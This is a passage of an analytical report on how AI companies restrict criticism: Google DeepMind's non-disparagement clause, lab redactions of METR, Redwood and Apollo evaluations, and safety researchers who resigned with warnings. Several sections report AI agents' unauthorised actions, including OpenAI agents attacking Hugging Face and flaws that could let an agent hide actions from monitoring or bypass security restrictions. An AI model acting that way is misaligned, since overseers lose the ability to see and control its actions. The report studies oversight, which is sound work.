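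Section 43J applies whether or not a contract mentions it, so Google gained no extra power by leaving out the exception Kirsch wanted. But an engineer who reads that she may never criticise the company could easily conclude that she can't report a crime either, and one added sentence stating the exception would correct that impression.

### How an unenforced clause can still deter

Suppose a former employee is deciding whether to give a critical interview. She thinks there is a 5% chance that Google will bring a claim against her, and that the claim would cost her £200,000 in damages and lawyers' fees. Her expected cost is 5% of £200,000, or £10,000, before she counts the stress or the harm to her career. Most people wouldn't pay £10,000 to give an interview, especially since the public would get most of the benefit. The figures are invented, and nothing suggests that Google has sued anyone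 under the clause.

The £10,000 average also obscures the outcome that frightens her. She will probably lose nothing, but if the claim comes and she has £50,000 in savings, it will ruin her. Her opponent would be a subsidiary of Alphabet, which Breese values at about $3.5 trillion.

If Google's promise persuades her that the chance of a claim is only 1%, her expected cost falls to £2,000, which may still be enough to keep her quiet. If Google deleted the clause, that cost would fall to zero.

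Google's record of not suing critics shouldn't reassure her much, because if the clause keeps people quiet, the company has nobody to sue. But Google has less leverage over her than OpenAI had over departing employees until 2024, because Alphabet's shares are publicly traded.

One employee told The Washington Post that if the clause isn't enforceable, "then the reason is to basically intimidate people". That doesn't necessarily follow, because companies often reuse old contract language without much thought, and Google may never have considered what a lifetime ban would mean for someone worried about AI risk. The former employee in the example faces the same £10,000 whatever Google intended.

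There is less evidence about how many people the clause has silenced. Liguori told the BBC that colleagues were "scared of retaliation" and that "you feel you are being watched". Some of that fear could exist without the clause. HR NEWS notes that Google fired American employees who had protested against Project Nimbus in 2024. Those protests included sit-ins, however, so the firings are weak evidence of how the company would treat someone who gave an interview.

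Other staff spoke up anyway. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the Pentagon deal in the spring, and that several criticised it in the press and on social media. Liguori was one of those who did so under their own names while still employed. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, she told Bloomberg that Google had encouraged worried staff to trust their leaders but had left everything "very broad".

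Many of the British staff also seem to have learned about the ban, or remembered it, only after Liguori's interview. If so, it can't have kept them quiet before then. The publicity may have made the clause more of a deterrent for them, at least until Google said it wouldn't enforce it.

### The case for the company

Confidentiality terms already protect Google's unreleased models and classified contracts, so loyalty is a better argument for a ban on criticism, at least while someone works there. A company can reasonably ask its engineers not to attack it in the newspapers, because customers and colleagues need to trust that staff who lose an internal argument won't immediately continue it in public. Google has kept the ban on criticism during employment for new hires as well. Spider's Web adds that an employee who criticises her employer isn't necessarily impartial. She may misjudge a risk,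 lack the full context, or object to a lawful business decision.

All of this can be true of former employees too. When someone who used to work on Google's models calls the company reckless, readers also take her more seriously than they would an outsider, and Google may be unable to show that she is wrong without revealing confidential work. That might justify restraining her for a few months, while her knowledge is fresh. But Liguori is 32, and under the terms she described she still couldn't criticise Google at 80, when she would know no more about its products than anyone else. Google has also decided that it can do without this protection against new hires, who will see the same kinds of secrets.

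The company's other main argument is that staff don't need to go public. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* quotes it as saying that its internal channels take concerns "ranging from business ethics to misconduct". Such channels can help an employee who has found a specific problem that a manager can fix. But Kirsch says his formal complaint about the clause changed nothing, although the company may have considered it properly and still rejected it.

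Breese reports that a senior manager refused Liguori's request to talk about Project Nimbus in a team meeting. Liguori then shared news articles in internal channels, and she says Google removed the ones containing the word "genocide" for breaking a rule against "aggressive language". Google can't tell staff that internal discussion is the proper place for a subject and also remove the subject from it. Still, an employer may well want to keep a bitter argument about a war out of its work chat, and Israel strongly rejects the accusation of genocide.

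Google hasn't explained why it changed the terms for new hires and left the existing contracts alone. The reason may just be that amending many agreements signed in different years takes legal work. Google could avoid most of that work by sending each person who signed the clause a short letter releasing them from the part that applies after they leave.

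## Company control over what researchers publish

The clause in Google DeepMind's contracts can deter critics by making them fear a legal claim. A lab can also limit criticism without threatening or dismissing anyone, by controlling what its researchers publish. It can delay a report, narrow its scope, or leave out its best evidence, and readers may never find out.

Google used its 2020 sensitive-topics review to control what its own scientists published. Some of the best-documented disputes since then concern third-party assessors such as METR. These assessors need confidential information to examine a lab's models or safety practices, so the lab can set conditions before they start.

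### How a lab can limit a report

The most direct way for a company to control what researchers publish is to require its approval first. METR (2026) opened its June 2026 post evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. Protecting secrets could explain the legal review, but it explains the communications review less well, because communications staff mainly look after a company's reputation. They may only have wanted to prepare for questions from reporters, though.

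A confidentiality clause can have a similar effect to an approval requirement. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Most of what an evaluator learns inside a lab is confidential, so the lab could use such a clause to block most of a report.

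An embargo delays publication, which makes sense when a report describes a security flaw that the company hasn't fixed yet. The delay does more harm when people are already using the model, or when a legislature will vote on a safety bill before the embargo ends.

A lab can also control research by choosing the question. If it asks an assessor only whether a model refuses dangerous requests, it won't receive a report that managers ignored their own safety rules. This is the hardest kind of control to detect because the lab doesn't have to delete any findings.

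Finally, a lab can redact passages from a report. It may do so to protect a trade secret, such as how a model is built, or to withhold information that could be dangerous, such as how to disable a monitoring system. Removing a passage that reveals only that executives ignored a warning is suppression. Real passages are often harder to classify, because a fact that would help a competitor may also be essential for judging a model's risk. A person who knew about past dealings between labs and evaluators told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments.

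Assessors have little bargaining power in those arguments, because a lab that dislikes a report can choose not to invite them back. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but labs give it access and free use of their models.

### The pilot at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents for misbehaviour. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers, who worked on OpenAI devices that "never left the premises".

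They found several vulnerabilities. One could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with the user's full permissions. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on all this, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish no more than that summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information from it. According to Hindustan Times, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. The pilot's terms barred the two groups from disclosing redactions independently, although they had been able to do so in some earlier evaluations. OpenAI therefore presumably agreed to let METR mention the redactions,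 but readers don't know what OpenAI removed.

On balance, the evidence suggests that OpenAI was protecting technical detail. A full account of how to evade a monitoring system could help an attacker. The summary also disclosed embarrassing flaws, which a company trying to hide bad news would have removed first. METR and Redwood said they hadn't designed the pilot to give the public a full view of the system, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*.

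The rule about disclosing redactions is harder to defend. A competitor or an attacker would learn almost nothing from a sentence such as "OpenAI removed two findings from this section", but readers would know that the summary was incomplete. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid the suspicion such a sentence creates, or the parties may just have written a poor first agreement. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

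Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's changes to METR's separate report on the Hugging Face attack went beyond protecting secrets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. But RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarises Reuters, reports that OpenAI also changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis. The researchers said that their main conclusions stayed the same.

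Protecting a trade secret can justify deleting a fact, but it rarely justifies changing the tone of a criticism. Still, this account is second-hand, and the earlier drafts aren't public. Nobody has shown a change like the one Reuters found when it compared a draft of Google's recommendation study with the published version, in which a warning had become praise.

### What Anthropic removed

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic evidently didn't stop it from publishing an unfavourable review of one. In October 2025, METR (2025) found that the redactions in Anthropic's report on sabotage were "justified on balance" and that the public version marked them accurately. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its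 models were used, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was much more heavily redacted. METR had studied internal data and interviewed employees over about 11 weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI was much of the reason.

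Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

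Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a fuller explanation from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders. He wrote that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic was right to make them.

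Commercial secrecy, one of McCandlish's two reasons, protects Anthropic. The other, keeping the roadmap private, might protect everyone if he is right that publishing it would make AI development faster and more dangerous. Both reasons support the same deletions, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. It isn't clear how this would have affected its choices, because evidence of rapid progress might attract investors but also alarm regulators.

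In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra had argued in September that evidence matters as well as conclusions, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control (Cotra, 2026). An engineer who certifies a bridge can apply a known standard, but an AI assessor has to rely more on her own judgement, and other experts can't correct it if they can't see what she saw. METR's account of the Anthropic assessment supports this argument, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

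### The public and private versions of a risk report

METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day. Anthropic had released a public version of the risk report in August and had also given METR a private version, written for a smaller audience.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up its research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would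 have been more informative than "less than two".

Trade secrecy poorly explains why Anthropic left out that uncertainty, because a competitor couldn't build anything with the knowledge that Anthropic's research might have sped up by slightly more than a factor of two. But the public sentence wasn't simply false, since Anthropic also wrote in private that its estimate was more likely too high than too low. It gave the public its best guess and left out how close that guess was to the threshold.

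METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic gave the public a more reassuring account than the one it had written privately, which is evidence that it reported selectively about itself. But it later let METR point this out, and that counts against the idea that it suppressed METR's criticism.

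### METR's access agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that assessors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what assessors could publish. The companies worried that an assessor working inside one lab might take its secrets to another. One proposal would have had lab employees observe the assessors as they worked.

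Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Both companies may have been describing the talks as they stood when they replied. One of the sources said Anthropic's position seemed to have changed by 8 October.

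A week later, Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the main terms:

- Six METR employees get Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams.
- Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions.
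- METR can publicly question a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.
- Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits.

Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Some of the exclusions matter more than others. METR rarely needs to know who a customer is. Any company would protect its confidential communications with lawyers, but legal privilege could hide a lot if Anthropic's lawyers ran the inquiry into a serious accident. The exclusion of architecture matters most, because METR may need that information to explain why a model's reasoning has become harder to read.

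METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Assessors at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at this level, is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Caution is easier to justify on that subject, since a careless paragraph could help someone make a weapon, but a right to approve an assessor's whole report goes further than a right to remove that paragraph. Assessors at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public.

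Anthropic compared the arrangement with banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is limited because Anthropic invited METR, whereas a bank can't choose its regulator.

METR's November assessment didn't test these terms. McCandlish said the work had begun well before the new programme and was separate from it, and Anthropic could redact anything non-public, a much broader right than the October agreement gives it. A better test will be the first embedded report in which METR wants to publish something that Anthropic would rather keep private.

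### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi quotes their terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
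| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |

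Apollo's agreement with OpenAI distinguishes secrecy from suppression. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot.

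The rule on interviews is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo, for example, that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from a log. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. But OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview, and an engineer may reasonably worry that a request for confirmation will reveal her as the source.

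Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI has the final say on too much of what the assessors investigate for the assessment to be independent. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, so some caution is warranted, but the restrictions it describes also appear in the assessors' own announcements. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, wrote that during his last week there he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and said nobody had a good answer.

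The choice of questions may restrict these assessments more than redaction does. As the blogger points out, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The public therefore won't learn from them whether a manager skipped a required test. OpenAI can fairly reply that this is a first phase, that no law required the assessments, and that it plans further work with at least METR and Transluce. There is no sign that OpenAI chose the questions to avoid a particular finding.

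On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to say whether models can act against users. If that is accurate, the right to explain limits has already proved useful, though it can't establish whether models can act against users.

### Unwelcome results that labs publish

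Labs also publish bad news about their own models. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to run a small shop in its San Francisco office. TIME's *Anthropic Let Claude Run a Shop. Things Got Weird* recounts that the model gave staff discounts whenever they complained of unfairness, bought about 40 tungsten cubes and sold most of them at a loss. Claude also claimed to be standing at the vending machine in a navy blazer. Over a month, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800.

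Two months later, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found "concerning behavior" in two of OpenAI's models, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models did less well at resisting some attempts to bypass their safeguards. Both companies switched off some of their usual protections to allow the tests.

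In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint review of the risks from AI they use internally. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR thanked them for giving it more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in previous evaluations.

These publications make it hard to believe that labs suppress every unfavourable result, but they are not all equally strong evidence. The shop cost Anthropic about $200 and made a funny story. In the joint tests, both companies could add that they had since released better models. METR's finding that Anthropic had understated its own acceleration was much more awkward for the company because it concerned its honesty with the public, and METR, an outside body, had negotiated the right to publish it.

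Nobody outside the labs can work out what share of bad results gets published, because the labs don't release a list of the tests they run. A lab could announce each major safety test before it starts, without describing the method, and outsiders could then ask about any result that never appeared.

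## Researchers who resigned in order to warn, 2023 to 2026

A researcher whose employer's lawyers won't approve a warning, or who doesn't want to ask them, can resign and publish it. Enough people have done this that David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026, opened his essay by calling it "something of a cliché", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

A researcher who resigns in order to warn hasn't always been silenced by her company. She may leave because her contract or her manager stops her from speaking. But she may also have said everything she wanted to say inside the company, failed to persuade anyone senior, and left because she no longer wanted to help. Her complaint is then about the company's decisions rather than her freedom to speak. It may be just as serious, but a better contract wouldn't resolve it.

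### Jan Leike, May 2024

Fortune (2025) counts the OpenAI board's brief removal of Sam Altman in late 2023 among several scandals that appeared to come from internal disagreements over safety. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people want), resigned in May 2024.

Leike gave his reasons publicly within days (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He complained that products had come to matter more than safety, and wrote that he had been "disagreeing with OpenAI leadership". He was senior enough to put his case to the people who ran the company, and they evidently didn't accept it. His account is of losing an argument rather than being silenced, although at the time OpenAI was still asking people who left to promise not to criticise it.

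"Safety culture" is hard for an outsider to measure. More concretely, Fortune later reported that OpenAI never gave Leike's superalignment team the 20% of the company's computing power it had promised. The reason is unclear, since a company short of computing power may give several teams less than it promised, but the reported shortfall fits Leike's complaint that safety work lost out to other priorities.

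By late August 2024, Fortune had listed eight more departures, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's. Some of the eight may have changed jobs for ordinary reasons.

### Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig, February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led the safeguards research team at Anthropic, posted his letter telling colleagues he was leaving on 9 February 2026. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that he was proud of his work and had achieved what he hoped to at the company. He thought the world was in danger from AI and a "whole series of interconnected crises".

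He came closest to criticising Anthropic when he said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He also described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026). But he didn't name any decision that Anthropic had got wrong or disclose any new facts about its models. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving.

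Sharma's letter gives no examples, so readers can't tell whether he was thinking of an unsafe launch or of the compromises people make in almost any company. The omission is a little surprising, since he said he would devote himself to "the practice of courageous speech". He may have felt bound by confidentiality, or he may not have meant to accuse anyone. Either way, the letter is weak evidence about Anthropic's conduct.

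Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in The New York Times on 11 February, the week OpenAI was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT. People tell chatbots about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and Hitzig called the result an "archive of human candor". She argued that advertising based on this archive could manipulate users in ways nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent.

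OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected the company to abandon these promises because it would come to depend on advertising revenue, and she compared its direction to Facebook's. She wrote that OpenAI "seems to have stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer".

The week before, Altman had defended the advertisements in a dispute with Anthropic, saying they would help keep ChatGPT free. In 2024 he had said he wasn't a fan of advertising and would use it only as a "last resort". His change of position somewhat supports Hitzig's view that OpenAI's commitments weaken when it needs revenue. Still, he hadn't promised never to run advertisements, and the newer pledges are more specific.

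Most of the facts behind Hitzig's essay were public, because OpenAI had announced the advertisements itself. She added a prediction about incentives, which outsiders can partly test by watching whether OpenAI keeps the labels and whether it rewrites its rules.

### Jacob Coxon's charge against two employers

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous quantities of data. His job was to help make models more capable, whereas most of the others who resigned with warnings had worked on safety or on AI's effects. He was less senior than Leike and, unlike Hitzig, had no newspaper platform.

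He announced his resignation from Anthropic on X in September 2026. ABC11's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, and most other accounts date the post to Tuesday (8 September). Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) dates it to Monday.

"Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote. He thought many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would behave as responsibly.

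Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints the whole thread in Turkish translation. Coxon called it an arrogant gamble to accept this race and enter its final stage, and said that a private company shouldn't be starting it on its own authority. He argued that anyone who tries to solve alignment in a hurry should be extraordinarily confident that there is no better option. He was hopeful that American labs could agree on a slower pace, which he thought was more likely after the attack on Hugging Face. He thought preventing a worldwide race might require a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

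In the thread, Coxon drew on his position as an insider when he wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports his account that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press and express fear in private. If he is right, some of the people who run these companies censor themselves too, perhaps to sound sensible.

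His interviews show that his charge against Anthropic was limited. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what would come later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that people sometimes used "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China to justify pressing on.

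Coxon had moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal interview. He found the company's efforts sincere, but had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down together. He feared events could be out of control by the end of 2027.

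When Coxon said that "neither company is acting responsibly", he was objecting to Anthropic taking part in the race at all. By his own account, he hadn't seen the company skip a safety test, though he had been there for only four months and might not have found out if it had. Outsiders shouldn't treat his objection as evidence that Anthropic's procedures are bad, and the company can't answer it by defending those procedures.

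Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Coxon's supporters and critics both call him a whistleblower, and that he rejects the word. He says he gave away no company secrets and only repeated in public what AI researchers say to each other privately. He did not complain that either employer had stopped him from speaking.

### The equity Coxon gave up

Coxon told Mills that Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before any of their equity vests. He left two months short of that, so he kept none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

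Coxon lost his equity under an ordinary rule that applies to anyone who leaves early, and he has not accused Anthropic of using the rule against him. Daniel Kokotajlo's case was different because OpenAI had threatened to take back equity he had already earned.

He didn't say how much the equity would have been worth. Nolan reports that Anthropic was aiming to go public as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so waiting until November would probably have paid well. Greed therefore doesn't easily explain his resignation. He still owns equity in OpenAI, which might benefit if Anthropic lost ground, but he accused OpenAI in the same post and asked for a slowdown that would presumably cost both companies money.

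After Robinson's essay in October, some people on X proposed requiring anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. Coxon had already disclosed some of this information. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) quotes one sceptic's joke that people find their moral compass once their descendants no longer need to work. Disclosure would help readers judge whether someone is sincere, but rich people can still be right about AI, and Coxon's loss doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

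### Colleagues who agreed with him and stayed

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the Associated Press's questions about Coxon's post. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X within a day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

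The leader of Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team also responded, in a personal capacity. He wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He said researchers have no reliable way to align their systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Nolan thought these replies set Coxon's resignation apart from earlier ones because current employees were confirming parts of his account. They confirmed what Coxon had said about the beliefs of people inside Anthropic, and Hubinger added the most damaging detail, that the company had no plan. But Hubinger didn't agree that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly.

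Hubinger's estimate is not far from views that researchers already held, although his covers only the next ten years. A 2022 survey by AI Impacts, which studies expert opinion on AI, found that the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was about people losing control of advanced systems. None of these figures comes from a calculation that an outsider could repeat.

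The replies are relevant to whether Anthropic silences its staff. Two team leaders felt able to say publicly, under their own names, that nobody knew how to make the technology safe. But Anthropic's leaders had themselves warned repeatedly about uncontrolled AI, so an employee attacking a particular launch would be a harder test of the company's tolerance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

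OpenAI gave no such endorsement at first. In the same week, it told reporters that on 28 August it had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its most capable release. Both companies had also taken steps to pause some training while they investigated their agents' unauthorised actions. They were therefore slowing some work and starting more ambitious work within the same few weeks, which is consistent with Coxon's description of a race.

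### Bilal Chughtai, September 2026

On 14 September, less than a week after Coxon's post, Bilal Chughtai wrote on X and LinkedIn that he had resigned from Google DeepMind in London, where he had worked on safety and alignment. Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post* quotes his belief that "we might be running out of time to avoid this outcome".

Chughtai reasoned that companies might build AI far beyond human abilities within a few years, and that researchers would not know by then how to make its goals match people's. He called their current understanding of that problem "extremely rudimentary", according to Asianet Newsable. Systems with other goals might escape human control, as OpenAI's agents had done on a smaller scale. He was still optimistic that companies could avoid this if they coordinated and ended what he called a "manic race".

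Chughtai disclosed little about Google in his post. He wrote that he had seen AI development there "first hand", but the two examples Hindustan Times quotes, a mathematical breakthrough and the attack on Hugging Face, involved OpenAI. He didn't accuse Google of breaking a promise or hiding a result.

Chughtai may have had no particular complaint. But he was a British employee of Google DeepMind, and five weeks later Andreas Kirsch published the contract clause that forbids some of its staff from ever criticising Google. It isn't publicly known whether Chughtai had signed it. If he had, warning about "AI companies" in general would have been much safer for him than warning about his employer, and readers could not have noticed what he left out.

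The Business Times' *Google DeepMind staffer says AI may ‘kill us all’ in exit post*, a Bloomberg report, says that Google did not immediately respond. The day before, Demis Hassabis, then in charge of DeepMind, had endorsed an essay by Amodei that called on the industry to slow down. He said its details still needed work and pointed to his own proposal for a body that would set safety standards. He and Chughtai apparently agreed about the general direction, so any disagreement was over whether Google was doing enough.

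### David Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson had written many of OpenAI's assurances about safety. In three and a half years there, he helped draft its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He was still advertising for someone to join his team on 10 September, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. His essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", appeared in The Atlantic on 3 October.

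OpenAI usually releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards, a method it calls "iterative deployment". Robinson called this trial and error and wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He reasoned that a company that finds problems by running its systems must let some of them happen first. When a chatbot gives a foolish answer, the harm is usually small and the company can correct it. More capable systems fail on a larger scale, and if people permanently lost control of one, the company would have no chance to apply what it had learned.

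He cited recent incidents as evidence that the failures were growing. In July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to 华尔街见闻's retelling of the essay, in a later case OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about a model but didn't shut it down, and someone had to stop the training run by hand two and a half hours later.

Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations or airports, which have enough backup systems that one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. He asked companies to draw more on safety expertise from other industries and, before building significantly more capable models, to develop the science needed to make sure that models behave safely when nobody is watching.

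Robinson's most informative statement about OpenAI was that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. One employee can't know everyone's career history, but he worked on safety at the company for years and would have had reason to look for such people. If he is wrong, OpenAI could easily correct him by saying how many it employs.

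Robinson's comparison has a weakness. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* observes that aviation and nuclear engineering learned much of what they know from disasters, some more than half a century ago. The industries he admires therefore also went through a long period of trial and error. He could reply that people were able to investigate an air crash and build a better aeroplane, but couldn't do the same after an irreversible loss of control.

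OpenAI's best course in the meantime is less clear. Some faults may show up only when a system is in use, so waiting may delay their discovery without making it safer. The new science that Robinson wants has no completion date, so OpenAI could fairly ask how long it would have to wait and whether its competitors would wait too.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. OpenAI also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

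Robinson claimed that OpenAI learns by failing, not that it never slows down, and a pause that begins after agents have broken into another company is consistent with that claim. Earlier monitoring is a better answer to him because it could stop a problem before it reaches anyone outside OpenAI, but only if an alarm actually stops the model.

Robinson wrote that his colleagues "try to make good choices", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), and he blamed a culture of extreme confidence and constant haste rather than bad faith. His essay came out within days of the news that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch, which covered his resignation, reported no connection between the two events.

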